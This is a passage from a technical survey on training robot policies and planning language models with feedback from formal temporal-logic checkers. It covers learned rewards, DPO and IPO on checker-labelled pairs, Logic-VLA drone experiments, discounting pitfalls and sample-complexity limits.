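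The proof of RLAF's theorem handles this mismatch through ε_t. The proof requires R̂ and R* to be close on the runs of both the trained policy and the best policy, but assumption 3 covers only the distribution that supplied the pairs. For the best policy, the proof applies ε_r as if the samples covered its runs. For the trained policy, it subtracts ε_t, which the paper describes as "residual misalignment or low-probability outliers" but never bounds. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the policy trained on the true reward scored −5.6, and the one trained on the learned reward scored −42.7. An inequality of the theorem's form would still hold there, with error terms totalling about 37.

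A second bound in the paper's appendix uses the learned reward's largest error anywhere, so it does not depend on samples. But it adds a term 2γᴴ/(1 − γ), where H is the number of automaton transitions needed to finish. With γ = 0.99 and five transitions, this term alone is about 190. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted returns of two policies can differ by at most 100, so the bound is uninformative here.

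The dynamic version addresses the mismatch directly, because the checker labels runs from the current policy and can correct the reward model where the policy exploits it. This is a good reason to prefer it in practice, but the theorem covers a policy trained on one fixed reward, and Alinejad and colleagues do not prove that alternating between reward and policy updates converges.

### When subtasks outweigh a safety rule

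The labels themselves can also be wrong about safety. This happens with the five delivery robot runs from the first section if "reach the dock" is the only subtask, w_s = 10, w_d = 1, and each run ends at its closest point to the dock. Run A scores 9.8, runs B, C and D score 10, and run E scores −4. D, the near-collision, ties with B and outranks A, which satisfied the whole rule. The subtask score therefore has no ranking guarantee, even before anyone fits a model to it.

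A violation can also help a run complete more subtasks. Suppose one robot collects its parcel, passes 20 centimetres from a person and delivers the parcel. Another collects its parcel and stops to let the person pass, and the recording ends with the robot 3 metres from the dock. The first scores 20 and the second 7. The first robot has permanently violated the specification, but the second can still satisfy it if there is no deadline.

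To prevent this, the automaton must track violations as well as progress. It needs a "trash" state, which it enters from any other state as soon as the robot comes within 1 metre of a person and which it can never leave. The scoring must rank runs that end there below all others, however many subtasks they completed, for example by giving them a fixed score below the lowest that any other run can get. The weight w_s must also exceed w_d times the largest possible distance, or a run that finishes the job far from the final goal could rank below one that leaves a subtask undone.

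Other specification-based methods already build safety in. The language in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) has a clause that requires a run to complete a task while always staying in safe states. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) penalizes the robot by β for each ordinary step and by β/(1 − γ) for entering a trash state, and ignores whatever happens afterwards. The second penalty equals the discounted total for taking ordinary steps forever, so a run that breaks the rule is penalized as much as one that never finishes, and more than any run that finishes safely.

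RLAF's automata could include trash states, but the ones in its experiments seem to track only progress. The warehouse automaton, for example, has six states for a five-step job, which leaves none for a violation. Deadlines also need extra states, because the automaton has to count elapsed time. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of subtasks when the subtasks depend on one another in complicated ways.

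### What fitting loses and gains

A trash state can make every label respect the safety rule, but the fitted reward may still rank an unsafe trajectory above a safe one. Karagulle and colleagues note that weighted STL prevents this for any choice of weights, but the margin loss doesn't restrict a neural network in this way. The loss penalises wrong orderings only among the sampled pairs, and training may not correct all of those. The ranking guarantee therefore covers the checker's labels but not the fitted reward that the learner uses.

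A checker's verdict on a whole run does not show which actions helped. A reward model learned from the checker's comparisons gives a reward at every step, and a good one can reward a robot for each metre it moves towards a parcel. Labelling a pair also takes very little work, so all 19,900 pairs from 200 runs can be used. The designer has to decide how to rank the runs, but not the exact size of each bonus and penalty.

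Feedback can be dense without a fitted model, though. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compile a specification directly into a reward that gives partial credit for completing subtasks and for progress within them. They prove that this partial credit leaves the optimal policy unchanged in deterministic environments. RLAF argues in its appendix that its learned reward is denser than a single reward at the end because it gives feedback at each automaton transition. A reward machine also gives feedback at those transitions, without any fitting. The case for the fitted model depends on faster learning in the six tasks, but the comparison with reward machines there is uncertain.

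A designer can also keep part of the checker's exact signal when training on the learned reward. RLAF's policy receives the automaton's state at every step, so if the automaton had a trash state, the training program could detect a violation immediately and either end the run or add a fixed penalty to the learned reward. Puranic and colleagues did something similar in 2021. They ended an episode as soon as it violated a hard rule, and at each step they added the exact robustness of the run so far to the inferred reward.

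## Training a policy directly on pairs labelled by a formal checker

A designer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the checker's pairs. The policy then has no separate reward model whose errors it can exploit, but it must still generalise from a limited set of pairs. Researchers developed this approach for language models and have since adapted it to robots and drones.

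### The price of leaving the starting policy

Training starts from a policy that can already do the task, called the reference policy π_ref, and penalises the new policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximise

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over the new policy's trajectories. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The first reason matters less here because a checker with correct inputs is accurate everywhere. But a formula rarely covers everything that makes a run good, and the penalty helps preserve the good qualities it leaves out.

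The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for satisfying the rule and 0 for violating it, and the reference policy satisfies it with probability p. The exponential multiplies the probability of every satisfying trajectory by e^(1/β) and that of every violating one by 1. Z is therefore p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and the new satisfaction probability is

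p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

| Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 83.1% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The penalty multiplies the odds of satisfying the rule by a fixed factor, so training can't bring a policy to 100% satisfaction if it starts below that, however small β is, or raise it above 0% if it starts there.

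Trajectories that satisfy the specification keep their relative probabilities. If the delivery robot's run A was twice as likely as run B, and both satisfy the specification, A is still twice as likely. The best policy therefore behaves like the reference policy but violates the specification less often. A reward that grows with robustness would instead shift probability towards runs with large margins, whether or not they are better deliveries.

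Real training falls short of this optimum. The formula assumes the policy can choose any distribution over trajectories, but no policy controls whether someone steps out of a doorway. The average satisfaction rate can also mislead. If a policy satisfies the rule 80% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest, its average is 40%, but this rises only to 48% at β = 0.5.

### Two objectives for pairs

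Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, reaches this optimum without computing a reward. Solving the equation for π* gives r(τ) = β · log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β · log Z. The unknown Z cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only reward differences. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected one l, let

h = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The quantity h measures how much the new policy has shifted towards w, relative to l, since training began. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β·h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each training step raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with a weight of σ(−β·h). This weight starts at one half and shrinks as h grows, but never reaches zero.

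This works well when judges disagree. If 80% of people prefer w, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.4, and the labels favouring l stop the policy from widening the gap further. A formal checker always labels w the winner, so the preference probability is 1, and σ(gap) equals 1 only if the gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that in this case the DPO optimum gives l zero probability, however strong the penalty is. In their test with three actions and one comparison per pair, DPO converged to always choosing the winner at every penalty strength they tried.

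Giving recorded violations zero probability does not ensure that the policy follows a safety rule, because the loss covers only recorded trajectories and a robot moving through continuous space will almost never repeat one exactly. Pushing a recorded trajectory's probability towards zero without limit can also distort the policy's behaviour elsewhere, and the penalty that should prevent this has lost its effect.

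Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduce, replaces the endless push with a finite target m:

loss = (h − m)²

A stronger penalty means a smaller m. The loss is zero at h = m and rises again if h exceeds m. In the paper's example with two actions that start out equally likely, the preferred one ends up with probability σ(m).

For yes-or-no verdicts, this matches the derivation above. If every pair contains one satisfying and one violating trajectory, the loss is zero for all pairs when training has multiplied the odds of satisfying over violating trajectories by e^m, where m is the target. A reward of 1 for satisfying and 0 for violating has the same effect when β = 1/m. A target of 2 raises a 40% probability of satisfaction to 83%, and a target of 5 raises it to 99%. Labels that are certain cause no difficulty because the designer chooses how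 much the odds change.

The match no longer holds when the checker ranks trajectories on more than two levels, for instance by counting rules. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the IPO optimum that depends on how often each behaviour appears in the comparisons. If the designer compares randomly drawn trajectories and settles ties by a coin flip, the implied reward gap between neighbouring levels is half their combined share of the sample. With the same rules, two neighbouring levels that together make up 10% of the sample are 0.05 apart, and two that make up 80% are 0.4 apart.

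IPO also ignores the size of a violation. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it sets the same target for every pair, however large the true gap. For the delivery robot, the pairs A–C and A–D would have equal targets, although C came 10 centimetres too close to a person and D came 80 centimetres too close.

A pair can reach the target and still be in the wrong order, because h measures change from the reference policy. If the reference policy makes a violating run 20 times as likely as a satisfying one, reaching a target of 2 divides that ratio by e², or about 7.4. The loss is then zero, although the violating run is still 2.7 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can fail in this way.

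The target also does not fix the probability of either run individually, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. Suppose a satisfying run and a violating run each start with a probability of 40%. Lowering them to 20% and 2.7% meets a target of 2 but halves the satisfying run's probability. The probability of other behaviour, which the checker may never have evaluated, rises from 20% to 77%.

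### Language models that write plans

The first of these experiments used DPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, the smallest Llama 2 model, now long outdated, wrote short plans for driving tasks. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model wrote several plans for a task such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. In a second query, it rewrote each plan using a fixed list of observations and actions, which could introduce mistakes.
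3. A parser turned the rewritten plan into a finite automaton.
4. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events in a model, combined this automaton with one for the traffic and tested the result against 15 LTL rules.
5. For any two plans for the same task, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred answer.

Training the model on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of rules its plans satisfied from about 60% to over 90%. Results improved on both training tasks and held-out tasks.

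In one right-turn plan, the car waits for a green light, looks for traffic from the left, checks for pedestrians and then turns. The model checker found a sequence in which the light turned red and another car arrived from the left during the pedestrian check, but the car still turned right. The researchers argue that a person reading the plan would hardly notice this. The trained model's plan checked for cars and pedestrians in a single step just before turning, and it satisfied all 15 rules.

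A left-turn example in the paper's appendix shows the limits of the check. Before training, the model's plan waited for the green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. It broke a rule about turning without a green arrow, presumably because the arrow could go out during the wait. After training, the model's plan turned as soon as the arrow was green and satisfied every rule, but it no longer waited for oncoming traffic.

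One of the 15 rules forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left. The new plan turns left whenever the arrow is green, so it can satisfy that rule only if the traffic model, which leaves out drivers who run red lights, never has a car coming from the left while the arrow is green.

The verdict therefore covers an automaton extracted from text, operating in an abstract model of traffic. The paper proves that the verdict carries over to the real system if the model includes every change the system allows. The check also assumes that every action succeeds, and it does not cover the vehicle's cameras, steering or brakes. The researchers gathered empirical evidence by running the plans in Carla, a driving simulator, where each of the five rules they report held in a larger share of runs after training.

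*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, does not need a formula for every new rule. A language model reads a plan and a rule in ordinary English and judges whether the plan complies. A small network, trained on 400 plans with model-checker verdicts, then predicts whether that judgement is correct. The method uses another 400 plans to convert the network's output into a probability. The combined judgement agreed with the model checker at least 95% of the time on driving tasks and at least 90% on tasks for a legged robot and a drone.

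A planner writes two plans for each task, and the plan with the higher estimated probability of compliance becomes the preferred one in the pair. Yang and colleagues trained a planner on 200 such pairs with DPO. They report that this planner, and another trained only on plans with high estimated probabilities, achieved compliance rates 10 to 20% higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. They measured compliance in this test with a model checker.

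However, the labels are no longer certain. If both plans comply, the label only shows which one the verifier assigned higher confidence. The probability estimate also assumes that new plans resemble the 400 driving plans used for calibration, so it is less reliable for a drone.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DPO to a model that writes planning problems in PDDL, a standard input language for planning programs. The preferred answer is a known-good specification. The rejected answer is an altered copy that a validator and a planner found to be unsolvable or to produce a much worse plan. The checking happens before training, which saves computation. But a script makes the alterations, so the pairs may miss mistakes that the model tends to make.

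### Logic-VLA

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied IPO to a simulated drone. It started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. It added an STL formula as a third input so that one policy could follow a different rule on each flight.

The data came from 3,000 collision-free drone flights through ten simulated warehouses, covering six tasks in which the drone had to visit regions in order. The researchers generated formulas from 90 templates that combined "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" with limits on the drone's three coordinates. A checker evaluated the formulas on the recorded flights, which yielded 8,886 examples of a flight satisfying a formula. The researchers matched 6,754 of these with at least one flight that violated the same formula on the same task, in a comparable setting and from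 a nearby starting point, which gave 13,494 pairs.

With this method, a single recording can be reused for many rules. A high flight may be preferred under one formula and rejected under another, and the checker can relabel it without a new flight or a human judge.

Before training the policy, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to process formulas. It took each formula as a graph of its operators and learned to help predict the robustness of recorded flights. They then trained the policy in two stages, first to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it was given, and next on the pairs with IPO, using the policy from the first stage as the reference.

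IPO needs the probability that a policy gives to a recorded action, which is hard to compute for π0.5. The model uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a block of actions, in directions predicted by a trained network. According to *CrossVLA* (2026), calculating an exact probability for such a policy takes too much computation to be practical. Wang and colleagues instead used the network's error in predicting these directions, treating a smaller error as a higher probability. *DEFLECT* (2026), which uses the same kind of substitute, stresses that it is not the exact log-probability. The IPO target therefore no longer corresponds to a known change in the odds of satisfaction.

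The checker's verdict applies to a whole flight, so the method averages the errors over several moments of each flight. To address the problem of both probabilities falling together, it also adds a penalty whenever the policy fits the satisfying flight worse than the reference policy did. *FlowPRO* (2026), another method for flow-matching robots, penalises movement away from the reference in either direction.

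The researchers tested the policy on 60 combinations of task, warehouse and formula from the training data, on 99 with familiar formula structures but new numbers, and on 56 with new structures. The policy flew each combination ten times. Two of the comparison methods trained on satisfying flights while also maximising a smooth version of robustness, and one gave robustness twice as much weight as the other. The table gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula and the percentage that completed the task.

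| Method | Seen: formula | Seen: task | New numbers: formula | New numbers: task | New structures: formula | New structures: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without the formula | 41.3 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 93.9 | 56.8 | 89.3 |
| Imitation only | 61.7 | 87.2 | 59.5 | 91.2 | 64.5 | 85.2 |
| Smooth robustness, single weight | 76.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 68.6 |
| Smooth robustness, double weight | 78.8 | 45.0 | 72.1 | 47.4 | 81.8 | 42.0 |
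| Logic-VLA | 82.0 | 89.0 | 74.8 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

Logic-VLA satisfied the formula most often in all three tests, and its task success was at most 1.8 points lower than that of the policy that never received the formula. On new structures, it satisfied the formula on only one more flight out of 560 than the double-weight method, so the two differed mainly in task success.

A useful drone has to satisfy the formula and complete the task on the same flight. The paper does not report how often this happened, but its table gives bounds. On seen formulas, Logic-VLA must have done both on at least 71% of flights, because its two rates, 82.0% and 89.0%, add up to 171%. The double-weight method did both on at most 45% of flights, and the single-weight method on at most 68.5%.

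Giving the policy the formula as text in the written instruction, instead of through the trained formula reader, also lowered satisfaction from 82.0% to 66.5% on seen formulas and from 74.8% to 70.1% on new numbers. Starting the reader from random values lowered satisfaction after the imitation stage from 61.7% to 46.7% on seen formulas.

### Why pairs did better than maximising robustness

On seen formulas, the double-weight method had higher mean robustness than Logic-VLA (2.33 against 0.81) but satisfied fewer formulas. Maximising robustness rewards extra margin even after the formula is satisfied. For example, if a rule requires the drone to stay above a certain height, climbing further always scores better, even when the next region to visit is lower down. IPO does not create this incentive, because its labels do not depend on extra margin and its target is finite.

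The choice of pairs probably helped too. Both flights in a pair came from recordings of the same task in comparable settings, so they differed mainly in whether they followed the rule. Imitation alone trains the policy on good flights without indicating which nearby alternatives to avoid. The second stage raised satisfaction on seen formulas from 61.7% to 82.0%, multiplying the odds of satisfaction by about 2.8. In the idealised formula, this would correspond to a β of about 1.

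The comparison does not rule out other explanations for the results. The researchers trained the robustness methods without any violating flights or any penalty for leaving a reference policy, and they report only two weight settings. A smaller weight or an added penalty might have preserved more task success. They also did not test DPO on the same pairs or run an ablation without the extra penalty on satisfying flights, so the support for a finite target is still mainly theoretical. None of the comparison methods used human labels.

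### Why violations remain

Logic-VLA still violated the formula on 18% of flights with formulas seen in training and on about 25% with formulas that had new numbers. Some violations are expected because even the ideal policy for a finite target gives them some probability. The finished system has no mechanism to block actions that would violate the formula. The formula is only an input to a neural network, which can process an unfamiliar threshold incorrectly.

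The training method adds further sources of error. Wang and colleagues kept only flights that clearly satisfied or clearly violated a formula, so the policy never trained on borderline flights. They also scored the violating flight's actions using camera images from the satisfying flight. Once the two flights diverged, they were scoring each action at a place where the drone had never taken that action.

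The pairs came from a fixed set of recordings, and the checker did not label the trained policy's own flights. In the tests, the drone flew for four seconds (40 actions) before using new images, which gave small errors time to grow. The worst flight on seen formulas had a robustness of −1.62, compared with −9.11 for the policy without the formula. On formulas with new numbers, the worst was −3.79.

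The tests were also easier than real flight in some ways. The simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, and the formulas limited only the drone's coordinates. No formula required the drone to keep a distance from a moving person, and a policy would have to estimate that distance from the drone's cameras.

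## Whether the policy that scores best obeys the rule

In the Logic-VLA tests, one comparison policy had almost three times Logic-VLA's mean robustness on familiar formulas but satisfied fewer of them. Such a mismatch can arise even when training works perfectly, because a specification ranks single trajectories, while training selects among policies that each produce many. Which policy it selects depends on how the training signal averages over those trajectories.

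Suppose policy P scores 0.1 on every run, while policy Q scores 2 on 90% of its runs and −1 on the other 10%.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Comparisons won, one run from each policy | 10% | 90% |
| Satisfaction probability | 100% | 90% |

The scores rank every pair of runs correctly, since all of P's runs come above all of Q's violations. Q still wins most comparisons. It also has the higher mean, which is the problem with robustness rewards that Krsmanović and Finkbeiner noted. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) avoid mean robustness as a training objective because it can favour a policy that does very well on a few runs and violates the rule often. For example, a policy that scores 10 on 20% of its runs and −0.5 on the rest averages 1.6, far above P's mean.

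A heavier penalty for violations helps only partly. If each violation subtracts M points and Q violates the rule with probability p, Q still outscores P whenever p is below 1.9/(2 + M). That limit is 63% for M = 1, 1.9% for M = 100 and 0.19% for M = 1,000, and no finite penalty brings it to zero.

### Rewarding satisfaction alone

The reward described in the first section, 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation, ranks P ahead of Q, by 1 to 0.9. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues prove that with a reward of this kind, for runs of limited length, any increase in a policy's true expected reward also increases its probability of satisfying the rule, even if training never finds the best policy. This is because their reward is a fixed bonus for each satisfying run, so a policy's expected total is proportional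 to its satisfaction probability.

The drawback is sparse feedback. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to visit three corners of a 25×25 grid in a fixed order. With the bonus alone, it had learned nothing useful after 50,000 training epochs. On a 16×16 grid with two alternative routes, the bonus alone worked well.

To give more frequent feedback, Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate the distance Φ the robot still has to cover across all remaining stages of the task. At every step they add the reduction in Φ to the reward. With this signal, the robot found runs that satisfied the specification on the large grid relatively quickly.

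They conclude from a standard theorem that the extra signal leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is only true if their formula is corrected. The reductions in Φ add up to Φ at the start minus Φ at the end, so failed runs lose more the further from the goal they finish. Suppose the bonus is 10. One policy succeeds in 50% of runs and otherwise finishes 10 metres away, while another succeeds in 40% and otherwise finishes 1 metre away. Ignoring the starting distance, which is the same for both, the first averages 5 − 5 = 0 and the second 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so the policy that obeys the rule less often scores higher. Setting Φ to zero at the last step of every run, successful or not, fixes this.

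### From a formula to a state the learner can see

Paying for satisfaction is harder when a rule covers an endless run, because no final moment exists at which to check it. The usual solution is an automaton with a different test for success. Suppose the delivery robot must keep returning to both the stockroom and the dock, and must never come within 1 metre of anybody:

□◇stockroom ∧ □◇dock ∧ □(distance to nearest person ≥ 1)

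Four states are enough to track this rule, starting from state 1:

| State | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs to visit the stockroom | 2 at the stockroom, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | Needs to visit the dock | 3 at the dock, otherwise 2 |
| 3 (accepting) | Has just finished a round | 2 at the stockroom, otherwise 1 |
| Trash | Has come too close to somebody | Trash |

As before, coming too close to a person leads from any state to the trash state. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it visits state 3 infinitely often. Automata with this test are called Büchi automata.

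Some rules, such as "eventually reach the dock and stay there forever", also require the policy to guess, because no finite part of a run shows that the final stay has begun. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) describes the standard remedy, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which gives the policy an extra action that moves the automaton but not the robot. Here, the policy uses that action to declare that the final stay starts now. If the robot leaves the dock afterwards, the automaton moves to the trash state.

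As in RLAF, the learner observes the pair (s, q), the states of the environment and the automaton. These pairs are the states of a combined system called the product. If T gives the environment's transition probabilities, L the labels of a state and δ the automaton's moves, then

T((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Because q records everything about the past that still affects whether the rule is satisfied, the reward can depend on the current pair alone. Training doesn't require T, because the program can read the labels at each step and update q. The obvious reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state.

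### How discounting can favour breaking the rule

Rewards in an endless run can add up to infinity, so learning algorithms usually discount later rewards. This favours speed even when the rule has no deadline. Suppose people are standing in the corridor to the dock, and the robot must always stay at least 1 metre from them and eventually reach the dock. If it pushes through now, it reaches the dock half the time and gets too close to somebody otherwise. It can instead wait in a side room, where a clear path to the dock opens with probability ε at each step, so waiting satisfies the rule with probability 1.

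This is the example of the gamble and the waiting state from the first section, for which Jothimurugan and colleagues calculate the discounted rewards. If the robot earns 1 for every step at the dock and nothing after a violation, the expected totals are:

- Push through: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- Wait: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, pushing through earns 49.5 and waiting earns 32.8. The optimal policy therefore breaks the rule in half its runs, even though another policy never breaks it.

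Pushing through scores higher than waiting whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 here. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 0.001, so the robot would wait. But for any γ below 1, pushing through becomes optimal again if the corridor is slow enough.

### What samples cannot settle

Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that for some rules about endless runs, no discounted reward works in every environment, whatever the discount factor. The designer has to choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, and for any reward chosen, there is an environment where a policy can be optimal for the reward but not for the rule. The result also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so adding an automaton's state does not avoid the problem.

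In a second result from 2021, both Alur's group and Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that no PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning algorithm exists even for "eventually reach the goal". This holds whether or not the algorithm uses rewards. A PAC algorithm takes a tolerance and a confidence level, collects a number of samples fixed in advance, and returns a policy that is within the tolerance of the best one with at least that confidence. The number of samples may depend on the numbers of states and actions but not on the unknown transition probabilities. PAC algorithms do exist for discounted rewards.

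The proof needs only two environments. In both, a robot stands at door 1 and can either wait there or go to door 2, from which it cannot return. One door opens with a tiny probability x at each step and the other never opens, and the environments differ only in which door is which. Waiting at the door that can open eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the learner stops after N observations and x is 1/(1000N), there is a 99.9% chance that it has seen neither door open. It then has the same data in both environments, so it chooses the same policy, which fails completely in one of them. Waiting for a fixed time at door 1 before moving on doesn't help, because x can be so small that door 1 would almost certainly stay shut for that long.

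This result does not apply to rules that can be decided within a fixed number of steps H. A door with a one-in-a-million chance of opening per step opens within 600 steps at most 0.06% of the time, so a learner that never discovers it loses almost nothing. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that PAC learning is possible for exactly these rules, which they call finitary.

Many STL formulas are finitary because all their time windows are bounded, as in "Reach the dock within 10 seconds". "Always stay 1 metre from people" is not finitary if the robot runs forever, since a one-in-a-million risk per step will eventually cause a violation. It becomes finitary if every run ends after a fixed number of steps. A designer who can impose such a limit gains a great deal in theory, but a large H may still require an enormous number of samples.

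### Translations that work under extra assumptions

For rules that apply indefinitely, one scheme discounts very little between visits to accepting states. Bozkurt and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and later reused it. Each step in an accepting state earns a small reward r and multiplies future rewards by 1 − r. Other steps earn nothing and multiply future rewards by 1 − r². A run that is always in accepting states earns exactly 1, while a run that visits them only n times earns at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which approaches zero as r does.

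In the corridor example with r = 0.01, waiting now earns 0.98 and pushing through earns 0.50. The gamble earns more only if ε is below about r², or 0.0001. For any environment, a small enough r makes the reward-optimal policy optimal for the rule. But Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the right discount factor depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) went further with eventual discounting, which discounts the reward for each accepting visit by the number of accepting visits so far rather than the number of steps. Waiting in the side room therefore does not reduce the reward, and the patient policy scores best for every ε and every γ.

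However, eventual discounting can still favour a policy that breaks the rule late. Suppose one delivery robot has a 0.1% chance of a near-collision in every round. It will break the safety rule sooner or later, so its satisfaction probability is 0. With γ = 0.99, it still earns about 91% of the maximum reward, because most violations come after discounting has left almost no reward for further rounds. Another robot gets stuck at the start in 10% of runs but otherwise works safely forever. Its satisfaction probability is 90%, but it earns 90% of the maximum reward, slightly less than the first robot. Raising γ to 0.999 cuts the first robot's share to 50%, so the second robot correctly scores higher. As before, how high γ must be depends on the environment.

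Long-run average reward is also unaffected by delay. In the corridor example, waiting averages 1 per step and pushing through averages 0.5. But if the reward comes only when the robot completes a round, a faster robot can score higher even if it breaks the rule more often. A robot that finishes a round every 10 steps without fail averages 0.1, while one that needs 5 steps but hits somebody early in 20% of runs averages 0.16. Le, Wagner and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for every LTL rule, a more elaborate reward with a finite memory makes the policy with the best average also the one most likely to obey the rule. Learning then converges to an optimal policy in the limit. This is compatible with the negative result because it guarantees nothing after any fixed number of samples.

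Bounds on the number of samples require knowledge of the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several kinds that are sufficient:

- A lower bound on every transition probability that isn't zero. If this bound is 1%, a learner that has tried a door 688 times without success can be 99.9% confident that it never opens.
- The map of possible transitions, without their probabilities. This shows directly which door can open.
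- The environment's mixing time, which measures how quickly its long-run behaviour settles down.
- Probabilistic limits on how long runs take.

These are realistic for some engineered systems, but a designer usually can't supply them for a robot among people, because nobody has measured the rare events.

Another option is to change the rule. In 2023, Alur, Bastani and colleagues studied a discounted version of LTL, in which early events count for more than late ones. This version translates directly into discounted rewards, but only because speed is now part of the rule.

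### Partial credit on endless tasks

Eventual discounting removes the penalty for delay but leaves the reward sparse. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add partial credit. In their setting, a robot must obey an LTL rule and also collect an ordinary reward, such as bonuses for passing through certain spots. Their method, CyclER, first lists the routes through the automaton that lead from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next, without needless loops. After each run, it assigns rewards in three steps:

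1. It divides the run into stretches that end at accepting states, plus any unfinished stretch at the end.
2. For each stretch, it measures progress along every listed route. A route with n transitions pays 1/n for each one that the run takes.
3. It keeps the payments from the route with the highest total.

Suppose the rule is to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. A run that reaches red and green but not yellow receives 2/3, whereas it would receive nothing if only accepting visits were rewarded. The method rewards each transition only once until the next accepting visit. Otherwise, a policy could collect unlimited reward by repeating part of a route without finishing it. Where the predicates have margins, a second version of the method also rewards getting closer to the next transition.

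Shah and colleagues prove that the expected discounted CyclER reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is within e of the satisfaction probability. The policy that earns the most CyclER reward is then within 2e of the best possible satisfaction probability. The proof assumes that there is some fixed step M after which no violating run visits an accepting state, and it requires

γ ≥ (1 − e)^(1/(M+1))

For e = 0.05 and M = 1,000, γ must be at least 0.99995. Assuming that such an M exists is a strong assumption. The robot with a 0.1% risk per round has none, because its first near-collision can come after any number of rounds.

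To combine the two goals, the method maximises the ordinary reward plus λ times the rule reward. A large enough λ gives the rule priority if there is a gap g between the highest possible rule reward and the best that any other policy can earn. The required size is

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (g(1 − γ))

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for one step. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. A finite set of policies always has such a gap, but a neural network can represent a continuum of policies with values arbitrarily close to the best. Shah and colleagues therefore choose λ by experiment.

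The CyclER experiments used three simulated worlds: the flat one with coloured regions, one where a robot visits four zones, and one where it presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, so higher is better.

| Training signal | Flat world | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and ordinary reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Eventual discounting and ordinary reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
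| Eventual discounting alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Two robustness-based rewards, each with ordinary reward | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eventual discounting, in the second row, has much the same optimality guarantee as CyclER. But in the flat world, policies trained on it ignored the rule and collected more than twice as many bonus points as the CyclER policies. A sparse reward can have the right optimum but provide almost no training signal to move a network towards it.

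CyclER's own results depended on λ. In a separate flat-world test, it averaged zero accepting visits at λ = 100 and 200, but about two at 300 and 400. Training on the CyclER reward without the bonuses gave 2.2 visits instead of 2.0, so pursuing both goals reduced visits only slightly. These figures count completed rounds in runs of limited length, whereas the theorem covers the probability of obeying an endless rule.

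Shah and colleagues also explain why robustness works badly for such tasks. On a finite recording, a run that completes the round once can score the same as one that completes it three times. A run that just enters the blue region and visits no other coloured region can even outscore one that has safely visited red and green.

### Recent rewards for rules with deadlines

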